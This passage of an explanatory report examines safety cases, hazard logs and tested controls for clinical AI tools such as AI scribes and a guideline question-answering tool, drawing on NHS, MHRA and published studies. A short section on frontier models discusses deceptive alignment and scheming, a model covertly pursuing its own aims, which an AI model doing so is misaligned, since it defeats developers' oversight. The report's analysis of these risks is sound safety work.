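The team first changed the prompts to tell the model to reformat and summarise only the data it received, without adding values or inferences. The team also required a nurse to check and confirm every document. It then judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so it stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the recorded values directly.

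Removing the function was a stronger control than the prompt or the nurse's review. A prompt makes an invented value less likely, and a nurse may notice one that still appears. A direct display prevents the model from inserting an invented temperature in that part of the document. The display can still show a reading that was entered incorrectly, and the next nurse has to read the values without a summary. But the hospitals lost little, because copying numbers from one screen to another doesn't require a language model.

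Chen and colleagues don't report that an invented temperature ever affected a patient's care, so this case is a near miss rather than an accident. The error influenced the team's decision about the design. They describe no confidence cue to warn nurses about doubtful values. Nurses were still responsible for the documents they confirmed, and the hospitals audited records, but nobody had to take the blame for harm because the team acted on errors it had seen in testing. A hazard log would preserve this reasoning for anyone who later proposes letting the model handle vital signs.

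The evidence on nurse review is weaker than it looks. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, but Chen and colleagues did not classify the edits, which could have been corrections, additions or changes of style. For one hospital, they report the same number of edited drafts in November as in October for each of the three shifts, which suggests a copying error. They also report drafting time and review time separately, but drafting accounts for about 13% of the total in every row of their results. The two times therefore appear to be a fixed split of one measured time, and can't show how long nurses spent checking.

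The team kept the model for summarising written reports, such as X-ray findings, where it "appeared more reliable", though nobody measured its error rate on them. The published prompts also have the model extract blood glucose readings and laboratory results, and Chen and colleagues describe no similar change for those. Because these are also numbers, the argument for displaying vital signs directly seems to apply to them too.

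The same control would suit some of the other cases. Air Canada's chatbot could have declined to explain refund rules and shown the policy page instead. A legal drafting tool could stop the model from writing citations and insert only those retrieved from a database, although the model could still misdescribe a real case. The control works best when the software already holds the correct information in a usable form. It is harder to apply to an AI scribe's main task, because there is no other record of the consultation to show instead of the note.

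### Why cases cannot give rates

Case reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they omit the uses that went well and the errors that nobody noticed or that people corrected privately. Charlotin's 2,184 rulings would amount to about 1% of the court filings written with AI's help if there had been 200,000 such filings, and about 0.01% if there had been 20 million. Nobody knows how many there were, and both percentages would still omit every false citation that went unchallenged.

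Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a barrister, classes 64% of his British entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. He warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors, and some of his entries are only suspected uses of AI. People representing themselves may use chatbots more often, or judges may check their filings more closely.

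The number of reports also depends on who checks for errors. In court, an opponent has a strong motive to look for false citations and can easily prove them false by checking published decisions. A clinical note has no opposing side, and the recording it was based on may no longer exist, so a small number of reports does not show that errors are rare.

The best-known failures are not representative either. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) discusses three failures of medical AI that she chose partly because they were well documented. She says they are neither a typical sample nor proof of cause. To estimate a rate for court filings, researchers would have to draw a random sample, find out which used AI and check every citation, including those in briefs that nobody had questioned.

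## How a safety case ties a failure to a control

The hospitals in Taiwan found made-up average temperatures in their model's output. They tried two controls, judged the remaining risk too high and took vital signs away from the model. A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning for every failure the team can foresee. The team starts writing it before the product goes into use, while other people can still challenge the reasoning and change the design.

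### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and car makers, health services and high-rise builders have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case covers only a stated use in a stated setting, so a hospital needs a claim that an AI scribe is safe in its own clinics, not a claim that it is safe in general.

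A safety case has five main parts. Many writers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each part its own name and shape:

| Part | Example for a scribe | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Clinicians remove most invented findings before signing | Goal (rectangle) |
| Argument | Each hazard in the log has controls that work | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Evidence | Results of a test with planted errors | Solution (circle) |
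| Context | Face-to-face GP appointments in English | Context (rounded rectangle) |
| Assumption | Clinicians check notes as carefully at work as in the test | Assumption (oval) |

The main claim goes at the top of a tree, and arrows run down from it to whatever supports it. A diamond under a claim means its support is unfinished. A circle can hold only a reference to data or results. "Clinicians review every note" is another claim, so it can't go in a circle and needs its own evidence, such as an audit of how long clinicians keep each draft open.

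A safety claim can be true of a useless product, because a scribe that produced blank notes would never hallucinate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for American defence systems, uses a broader document called an assurance case. The main claim of an assurance case is that the system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

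### From the stated use to the residual risk

A safety case starts with a statement of what the system will be used for, such as drafting notes of face-to-face appointments for the clinician who was there. Using the system for telephone calls would need separate evidence. Keeping to the stated use is harder with language models, because users can type their own instructions. NHS England warns that a clinician could unintentionally prompt an AI scribe to produce output beyond its intended purpose, such as feedback on their own performance.

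The team then lists hazards. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes going through each function of the product and asking "what if" questions. For a scribe, the team might ask what would happen if a note arrived late or went into another patient's record. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, a published example for referral software, lists 34 hazards. Of these, 11 concern referrals, 11 are generic, three are specific to mental health and nine depend on how an organisation deploys the software.

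The team rates each hazard for severity and likelihood, then looks for controls. The best control is to eliminate the hazard, as the Taiwanese hospitals did. If that's impossible, the team looks for ways to make harm less likely or less severe. Each control also needs an owner. *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, from Concentric, is for hospitals that use the company's consent software, and it has a separate list of the controls that the hospital must put in place. For example, the maker of a scribe can supply a filter, but clinicians also need time to read the scribe's output, which only the hospital can give them.

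Someone with the authority to accept the residual risk then has to do so or pay for more controls. Under British safety regulation, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to Feakins and colleagues, the risk owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* calls a residual score of 2 or less broadly acceptable. All 11 of its referral hazards met that standard, but seven of the other 14 hazards it scored had a residual score of 3.

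After release, incidents and audits test the original ratings. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires version control or timestamps in the hazard log, so readers can see when a rating changed. NHS England also says hospitals should collect and analyse their own monitoring data on scribes, independently of the manufacturer.

### Who has to do it

The legal duties differ by country and by type of product:

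| Who | Rule | Main requirements | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of health IT for England | DCB0129, version 4.2 | Clinical safety officer, hazard log, safety case | 2018 version, under review |
| Organisations in England that use it | DCB0160, version 3.2 | The same, for their own setting | 2018 version, under review |
| Makers of medical devices | ISO 14971 | Risk management from design to use | 2019 edition |
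| Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The two English standards require two safety cases for the same product. A clause quoted in Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) requires the maker to give its report to each organisation that receives the product. The hospital then writes its own, because the maker can't know how the hospital will train staff or schedule appointments. Both standards apply whether or not the product is a medical device. They have mattered more for scribes since July, when the MHRA left some of them outside device regulation.

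The legal force of the standards is not entirely clear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the work is "legally required". But a background paper for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since created stronger powers, which include a duty to comply from July 2025 and extend to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

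NHS England says the review's public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It promised a report on the responses, but none seems to have appeared by early October. In 2025, 11 focus groups supported keeping the standards mandatory, and all found gaps, including AI governance. They also considered the current arrangements for checking compliance insufficient.

The consultation may not close the AI gap. In the guidance and support part of its questionnaire, NHS England asks whether the implementation guidance should cover AI. It says changes to the standards themselves will probably come from answers to a different part. The revised standards could therefore leave most of the detail on AI to guidance.

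ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It requires a risk management file rather than a safety case, but much of the content is the same. It also ranks controls by the order in which makers should try them, starting with a safer design, then protective measures, and only then information for users, which makes a confidence cue or a warning the weakest kind of control. Kapusta and colleagues note that a companion document, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, applies the standard to machine learning. According to the government's *Requirements of the manufacturers PMS system*, device makers in Great Britain must also regularly review what they have done under their monitoring plan and document each review.

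Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions that state a high-risk system's accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay aware of automation bias and override an output. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The 2028 date could apply to a scribe if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

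### Error rates for the hazard log

To rate likelihood, a team needs to know how often the product makes each kind of error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes against consultation transcripts. Two doctors read each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

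| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hazard log that covered only hallucinations would leave out most of the serious errors.

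Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, which nothing in the transcript supported. Another 56 negated a relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that tells colleagues or the patient what to do next. Just over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned medical history, medication, allergies or family and social circumstances.

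These rates are averages over 18 set-ups, most of which differed in their prompts or in the steps the software followed. One set-up, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, and the team rejected it. Another started from a deliberately bad note. In a third, clinicians wrote the notes, and the totals appear to include those notes. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and nearly all the consultations were the same 25 mock appointments. The team began with transcripts, so the rates exclude errors from mishearing the audio.

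Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Tortus AI at the time, and the study started with prompts from the company's own product. The doctors who labelled the errors were paid volunteers, but the company's senior clinicians made the final decision on each label. The figures may still be right, but a hospital should want someone outside the company to repeat the count.

The two best set-ups did much better than the average. One produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues describe such rates as better than human, based mainly on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but left out less.

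### One hazard, worked through

Suppose a GP practice wants to know how often a signed note will contain a major hallucination. Asgari and colleagues found 84 in 12,999 sentences, or 0.646%. If a note has 20 sentences and errors are independent, the share of drafts with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00646)^20 = 12.2%

Suppose also that a filter removes half of these errors and the clinician catches 60% of the rest. Then a fifth of the errors survive (0.5 × 0.4), and the share of signed notes with at least one is

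1 − (1 − 0.001292)^20 = 2.6%

Only the 0.646% comes from measurement, and even that may not describe the practice's own product. The other inputs are assumptions:

| Assumption | Basis | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A note has 20 sentences | Illustration | At 29 sentences, the average in the study, the results are 17.1% and 3.7% |
| Errors are independent | Convenience | If errors cluster in difficult consultations, fewer notes contain them but those notes contain more |
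| The filter removes half | Illustration | With no filter, 5.0% of signed notes contain an error |
| The clinician catches 60% of the rest | Illustration | At one-third, close to what doctors managed with planted errors, the result is 4.2% |

The practice could then write this entry in its hazard log:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A signed note contains a finding, diagnosis or plan that did not come from the consultation |
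| Cause | The model writes text that is usual in such notes, and the clinician does not notice |
| Possible harm | A colleague relies on the note and delays treatment |
| Severity | Considerable: severe injury to one patient, with recovery expected in the short term |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium (12.2% of notes) |
| Controls and owners | Filter (maker); review before signing (practice) |
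| Likelihood after controls | Low (2.6% of notes) |
| Risk score | 3 before controls, 2 after |
| Monitoring | Compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings each month |
| Reopen the entry if | The model, prompt, filter or type of appointment changes, or the audit finds more errors than expected |

The severity and likelihood categories follow Asgari's scales, where "low" means roughly 1% to 10% of notes and "medium" means 10% to 60%. Rating the harm as "considerable" is a judgement, and the scores assume a risk matrix that gives considerable harm 3 points at medium likelihood and 2 at low. The monthly comparison is possible only if the practice keeps some recordings after sign-off.

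Broad categories can hide what a control contributes. The filter alone would bring the figure down to 6.3%, which already counts as low. The clinician's review would not change the score, so a manager reading only the scores might conclude that it was unnecessary. "Low" can also sound too reassuring, since a hospital that signs 1,000 notes a day would still file about 26 with a major hallucination.

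These are notes with errors, not injured patients, and most of the errors may never affect anyone's treatment. Risk usually means the likelihood and severity of harm, so a team that uses the share of faulty notes as the likelihood is overstating it. The team may have no better figure, because nobody knows how often a false line in a record leads to an injury.

### Errors that defeat both controls

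The calculation multiplies the share of errors that gets past the filter by the share that gets past the clinician. This is correct if the 60% comes from a test on drafts the filter has already processed. A practice is more likely to have a figure from unfiltered drafts, and the errors a filter misses may be harder to spot.

Suppose half of the major hallucinations are obvious, such as a drug nobody mentioned, and half are plausible, such as a normal chest examination. The filter and the clinician could perform like this when tested separately:

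| | Filter removes | Clinician catches | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Plausible errors | 20% | 30% | 56% |
| All errors | 50% | 60% | 29% |

Multiplying the overall figures predicts that 20% of errors survive, but the true share is 29% because the clinician catches only 42% of the errors that remain after the filter has removed most of the obvious ones. As a result, 3.7% of signed notes contain a major hallucination, rather than the predicted 2.6%.

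In general, if the filter removes a share f of errors and the clinician alone would catch a share r, the share that survives both lies between

max(0, 1 − f − r) and min(1 − f, 1 − r)

With f at 50% and r at 60%, anywhere from none to 40% of the errors could survive, so the share of signed notes with a major hallucination could be anywhere from zero to 5.0%. Testing each control alone would give the same results across that whole range. The range also assumes that clinicians read as carefully as before. If they relax because they know there is a filter, more errors could get through.

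The practice can avoid the problem by testing the two controls together, with errors planted before the filter runs. It can also choose controls that fail in different ways. For example, if the software transcribes a drug name incorrectly, a filter that compares the note with the transcript can't catch the mistake, because the transcript contains it too, but a clinician who remembers prescribing the drug might.

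### A small argument tree

The hazard log records what the practice believes about each hazard. The argument shows whether it has good reason to believe it. For the scribe, the tree might begin like this:

- Claim 1: The scribe is acceptably safe for drafting notes of face-to-face appointments at this practice.
  - Context: Adult patients, consultations in English, a named version of the model, and a clinician who signs each note the same day.
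  - Argument: Controls bring every hazard in the log to an acceptable level.
    - Claim 2: No more than 3% of signed notes contain a major hallucination.
      - Assumption: Notes have about 20 sentences, and errors are independent.
      - Claim 3: No more than 12.2% of drafts contain one. Evidence: the count by Asgari and colleagues, for a different product.
      - Claim 4: The filter removes half of them. Evidence: none yet.
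      - Claim 5: The clinician catches 60% of those that the filter leaves. Evidence: none yet.
    - Claim 6: Few signed notes lack important information. Evidence: none yet.

This safety case isn't ready to sign. The tree shows that the 2.6% in the hazard log depends on two figures nobody has measured and a third from somebody else's software. Claim 6 has no support, although major omissions were more common than major hallucinations in Asgari's study. By recording these gaps, the case can show the practice which tests to run next, even though it can't yet justify using the product.

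### Statistics in place of proof

Critics often object that safety cases suit only machines whose behaviour engineers can predict. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test an AI model under every condition, and that small changes in input can produce large changes in output. A claim about a scribe's notes is therefore based on a sample of them.

Small samples support only weak claims. One of Asgari's best set-ups had no major omissions in 25 notes, but the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is still 11%. To claim a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, a team would need about 3,000 notes with no major omissions. Asgari's doctors received £5 for each note, so having two doctors check each of 3,000 notes would cost £30,000 before any senior review. Asgari's team also picked out its best set-ups after comparing results on the same few consultations, which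 makes those results look better than they would on new consultations.

Safety engineers have never promised zero risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant always has some risk of a radiological spill, and its safety case argues that the risk is acceptably small. Kapusta and colleagues likewise aim for "sufficient confidence" instead of proof.

Teams can also reduce how much of the argument depends on statistics. Suppose the practice starts using the scribe for telephone calls and adds a rule that blocks the examination section in notes of those calls. The rule is ordinary software, so a tester can check it completely, and it works however often the model invents an examination. The model could still put a false finding in another section, so the practice would need statistical evidence for that part of the claim.

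Gigiu proposes adding another kind of evidence, from methods that try to explain a model's output. His framework keeps the existing NHS documents and adds explanations at five points, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release. Global explanations show which inputs generally influence a model, so they could reveal hazards such as reliance on biased data. Local explanations show what influenced a particular output, which could help a reviewer check whether the reason makes clinical sense. During use, a change in the explanations might reveal model drift before anyone notices a rise in errors.

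Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This kind of system uses a limited set of inputs, such as heart rate and temperature, so an explanation can list how much each one contributed. A scribe's note is harder to explain this way. For language models, Gigiu considers methods that display the model's attention to particular words or summarise its reasoning, but a summary of reasoning is more generated text and can also be wrong. Even an accurate account of why the model invented an examination wouldn't show how many other notes contain invented examinations. Explanations could help a team find hazards and investigate incidents, but they can't replace error rates. Gigiu hasn't tested whether the proposal leads to safer decisions.

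### Evidence that expires

The evidence in a safety case applies to the version that the team tested. A small change can invalidate it, even one that should make the product safer. Asgari's team expected that extracting facts from the transcript first would keep the notes precisely organised. Compared with an earlier set-up, the change raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, with 25 notes tested for each set-up. The model was the same, and a hospital using the product might not have known that anything had changed.

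Kapusta and colleagues respond by making assurance conditional on continued work. Their framework requires a plan for maintaining assurance, with new tests at set intervals or after particular events. An argument tree makes retesting more manageable because it shows which claims depend on the part that changed. If the maker replaces the scribe's model, the practice has to retest the drafts, the filter and the clinician's review of what the filter leaves, but not the rule that blocks examination sections.

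This works only if the practice learns of the change. Its contract could require the maker to name the model version, give notice before replacing it and supply new results on a fixed set of consultations. The fixed set makes the versions easy to compare, but the maker may gradually tune the product to it, so the practice also needs fresh cases. A maker that updates its product every week can't pay doctors to check 3,000 notes each time. It has to release less often, accept weaker evidence or use automated checks whose errors it has measured.

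### Arguments that start from the answer

People who write safety cases usually want the product to go ahead. They can collect favourable tests, leave out awkward hazards and adjust a severity rating until the score is acceptable. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that satisfies a requirement without affecting the design. Feakins and colleagues report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases for AI harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

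They reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that the fault lies in writing it at the end. This describes good practice fairly, but it doesn't show how often real teams follow it. A team that begins early can still be biased, so it helps to write down in advance which result would stop the release, and to have somebody outside the team look for missing hazards.

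Safety cases in English health care get limited outside scrutiny. Suppliers on NHS England's scribe register certify themselves, and NHS England does only "preliminary completion checks" on their documents. A hospital's clinical safety officer may be the first independent person to examine the maker's argument, and the officer's employer has probably already decided it wants the product.

The same concerns have arisen over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have proposed safety cases for these models, often citing the method's record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, argue that most of the proposals use the term without following the method, because they concentrate on showing that a finished model doesn't do anything dangerous in tests. Engineers make an aircraft safe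 by reducing its hazards throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is no substitute for that work.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published example claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't explain why the evidence justifies the claim. Another proposal is to read a safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and were rejected by authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence. An opposing argument might still help, because a reviewer whose job is to prove a product unsafe might find what its makers overlooked.

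Feakins and colleagues draw their own GSN tree for a frontier model. It covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each branch includes controls during development, at release and afterwards. For example, developers could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and add guardrails for any remaining risk.

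The structure carries over more easily than the ratings do. A practice can count false sentences in notes and set a limit on how many it will accept. Developers have no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply. They mention a training method that reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Whether the remaining rate is acceptable depends on what a scheming model could do outside the tests. They note that if it could cause an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and reducing the likelihood would not make the product of the two small. They suggest using ALARP instead, but somebody must still decide when further precautions cost too much. Frontier AI has few established standards to guide that decision, and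 the company that wants to release the model may be the one deciding.

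## Tests of workflow controls in clinical products

The GP practice's safety case had no evidence that its filter removes half of a scribe's major hallucinations. A few developers have begun to measure such controls in AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where makers of AI medical devices test their products with advice from the MHRA and discuss unclear rules with it.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a pilot that ended in March 2025 and drew 40 applications, of which five went forward and four finished. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), seven products took part in a second phase that ended in March 2026, and the government has funded a third phase for three years. Some products were tested only in workshops, where experts discussed invented scenarios. Others also went through virtual tests on prepared data, or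 ran alongside real care without anyone using the test output to treat patients.

In the second phase, the MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the developers ran the tests and analysed the results. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes the case studies as the participants' own work, not regulatory policy.

### A tool that declines to answer

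AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a question-answering tool for clinicians, uses retrieval-augmented generation. It first searches a fixed collection of documents, mostly from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages and cites them. The tool abstains when the search fails, rather than when a confidence figure is low, which is a form of selective prediction.

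AutoMedica compared two versions of the tool with ChatGPT-4o. Doctors asked questions without knowing which system they were using, and people checked every answer.

| | Questions | Hallucinations | Answers wrongly withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, first version | 333 | 0 | 35 (10.5%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, first round | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| SmartGuideline, later version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
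| ChatGPT-4o, second round | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

(The first round counts only major hallucinations.)

The first row comes from the MHRA's workshop report. The MHRA's later pilot report gives 413 questions instead of 333, which lowers the share of withheld answers to 8.5%. Since 413 is 333 plus ChatGPT's 80, somebody may have added the two groups by mistake.

Zero hallucinations in 333 answers doesn't mean that the tool never hallucinates. If the true rate is p, the chance of 333 clean answers in a row is

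(1 − p)^333

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.9%, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 0.9%. At that rate, a hospital whose staff asked 1,000 questions a week could get about nine major hallucinations in that time. The later version's 436 clean answers lower the limit to about 0.7%. Both limits assume that the test questions resemble the ones clinicians ask at work.

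The difference from ChatGPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, but some of it comes from the definition of a hallucination. In the second round, 12 of ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations included correct information that the source material did not support. A general chatbot draws on its training data, so this definition can count correct information as a hallucination. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better.

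### What the refusals cost

For every 1,000 questions, the first version of SmartGuideline avoided about 75 major hallucinations but wrongly withheld about 105 answers. It was therefore the safer choice if a major hallucination does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongly withheld answer. Many clinicians would probably accept that tradeoff, because they can look up a withheld answer in the guideline, whereas a hallucination might lead them to choose the wrong drug.

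The later version nearly removed the trade-off. The first version could search only NICE guidelines, although many of the test questions concerned medicines, and it had little ability to rephrase a question. Some of the 35 refusals may not have been errors, because refusing was the right response if the first version had no access to the drug information. AutoMedica added data from the British National Formulary, a standard reference on drugs, and performance improved. Wording still mattered in the later version. It answered when asked about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but not when asked for "referral criteria".

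The MHRA's pilot report says that a withheld answer carries no clinical risk because there is no information to act on. Some participants at the MHRA's workshop had argued that missing information can do as much harm as a hallucination, especially when clinicians don't know it is missing. The two views partly concern different failures. A refusal is visible, whereas an answer that gives the right drug but leaves out a contraindication looks complete. The SmartGuideline study counted an omission only when the tool gave no answer, so its 1.1% omission rate excludes incomplete answers.

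The study's risk scores also make SmartGuideline look safer than they should. AutoMedica multiplied a likelihood score by a severity score, using the highest of each across hallucinations and omissions, which gave ChatGPT a 9 and SmartGuideline a 2. But SmartGuideline received the lowest severity score for hallucinations because the test had found none. Severity describes how bad an error would be if it occurred, and a wrong dose is equally dangerous from either system. With ChatGPT's severity score of 3, SmartGuideline would have scored 6.

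A curated collection also passes on the weaknesses of its documents. In a session with 19 trainee GPs, 28% saw potential for bias in the answers, mostly because they felt the guidelines did not always represent diverse populations. Other clinicians said the tool needed their hospital's local guidance to be really useful.

### Making the answers repeatable

AutoMedica set SmartGuideline to choose the most likely next word every time, a method called greedy decoding, which is the same as setting the temperature to zero. The team submitted 1,000 questions ten times each and compared the answers. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the answers scored 0.58 for matching short phrases and 0.69 for matching longer ones. They scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning.

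The wording therefore still varied, even though the MHRA's report describes the outputs as deterministic. According to the report, most of the variation was in phrasing rather than content, which fits the high scores for meaning. But those scores are averages, and "give 5 mg daily" and "give 50 mg daily" would score as very similar on most measures of this kind. A test for clinical use should also compare the doses, drug names and negations in the ten answers.

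The report also gives a semantic entropy of 7. Under the formula described earlier, ten answers to one question can score at most 2.30, so this figure must come from a different calculation and can't be compared with semantic entropy values reported elsewhere.

### A filter for a scribe's notes

TORTUS is an AI scribe from TORTUS AI, whose staff also wrote the study by Asgari and colleagues. The company tested two controls that were already part of the product. One, called the Shell, splits a draft note into short chunks and checks whether the transcript or anything the clinician has typed supports each one. It removes or rewrites unsupported chunks and checks the rewritten text again. The other, called the Context Guardrail, examines what the clinician types into a free-text box and is meant to block improper instructions, such as a request for a diagnosis and treatment plan based on the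 patient's symptoms.

The company's two main measures were precision and "drift". Precision is the share of a note's chunks that the transcript or typed text supports. Drift is the share that lack support and could influence care. GPT-5.2 answered three yes-or-no questions about each unsupported chunk: whether it could change a diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect clinical decisions in some other way. A chunk counted as drift if any answer was yes. The company calls this text out of scope because it sells the scribe for documentation, not for making decisions.

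One flagged chunk included a statement that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work. Nobody had said so in the consultation, and a doctor who read it might rule out a lung disease too soon. Another included advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given.

The company ran the virtual test on simulated consultations and entered an unusual or improper instruction in the text box each time. For the real-world test, it reprocessed live consultations in the background with each control on or off, so clinicians saw no change.

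| | Both off | Guardrail only | Shell only | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks with drift, simulation | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Chunks with drift, real use | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Notes with any drift, simulation | 56% | 42% | 13% | 10% |
| Notes with any drift, real use | 39% | 30% | 17% | 20% |

(The text of the case study gives 1.3% for real use with both controls on.)

Together, the two controls removed about 86% of the drift in simulation but only about 55% in real use. The real-use figure is close to the half that the GP practice assumed for its filter, but that assumption concerned major hallucinations, and drift is a much broader category. Even with both controls on, one in five real notes contained at least one flagged chunk.

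### Why the simulation looked better

Real consultations vary more than simulated ones. Patients interrupt, several people talk at once and the microphone picks up noise. Clinicians using TORTUS also choose from hundreds of note templates. In the company's statistical model, quality varied much more between real notes than between simulated ones.

The instructions in the simulation may also have made errors easier for the Shell to catch. If an instruction prompts the model to add a treatment plan that nobody discussed, the addition should be easy to catch because nothing in the transcript supports it. A slight overstatement of something the patient said is harder to catch and is probably more typical of ordinary errors.

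The Context Guardrail had no statistically significant effect on drift in real use. Only about 15% of consultations had anything in the text box, and clinicians rarely typed the kinds of instruction the guardrail was designed to block. The share of notes with drift fell from 39% to 30% when the guardrail was added. If notes with typed text drifted as often as the rest, even a perfect guardrail could have lowered the share only to about 33%, so the fall probably includes ordinary variation between runs. With the Shell on, adding the guardrail appeared to raise the share from 17% to 20%, which may also be variation.

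The guardrail could still be worth keeping to stop the rare user who tries to misuse the product, but the real-world test included too few such users to show whether it would. The MHRA's expert committee concluded more generally that developers may prepare for rare conditions and miss the variability that occurs in practice.

Some of the apparent benefit in real use came from the clinicians. Notes drifted less when the clinician had typed in some context, probably because the software then had another source to check the note against. This finding is observational, and clinicians who take the trouble to add context may also conduct clearer consultations.

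A hospital can't use the drift measure to separate dangerous unsupported chunks from harmless ones, because GPT-5.2 judged nearly every unsupported chunk capable of affecting care. In real use with both controls off, 3.0% of chunks were unsupported (precision was 97.0%) and 2.9% counted as drift. The other conditions show the same pattern. The third question is broad enough to allow that judgment, since almost anything in a medical record could plausibly influence somebody.

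The simulation's breakdown of drift by type contains an error. With both controls on, it lists drift affecting diagnosis in 0.3% of notes, prescriptions in 1% and other decisions in 12%, but the last figure can't be right if only 10% of notes had any drift. The breakdown still suggests that most of the flagged text concerned neither a diagnosis nor a drug.

### Checking a product after an update

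NHS England tested ways to monitor Safe Summarisation, its prototype for summarising the notes from a hospital stay. The tool extracts exact quotations from the notes, writes a summary from them and lists points for the clinician to check. The clinician can accept each section, edit it or have a person rewrite it.

The monitoring was part of a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes a developer expects to make, the tests each change must pass and how to return to the old version if a change fails. Draft regulations published in 2026 provide for these plans, but only for devices that an outside body must assess. NHS England intends to certify its tool itself, so it would follow its plan voluntarily.

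A language model, Claude 3.7, scored each summary on five measures:

- groundedness, the share of sentences that the notes directly support
- completeness, the share of important points that the summary covers
- conciseness
- readability
- toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful language

The team then replaced the summarising model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between two sets of scores:

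D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of summaries that score x or less. If half of the old summaries and a fifth of the new ones score 0.8 or below, the gap at that point is 0.3. The test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as D. Because it compares the whole spread of scores, it can detect a change that leaves the average unchanged.

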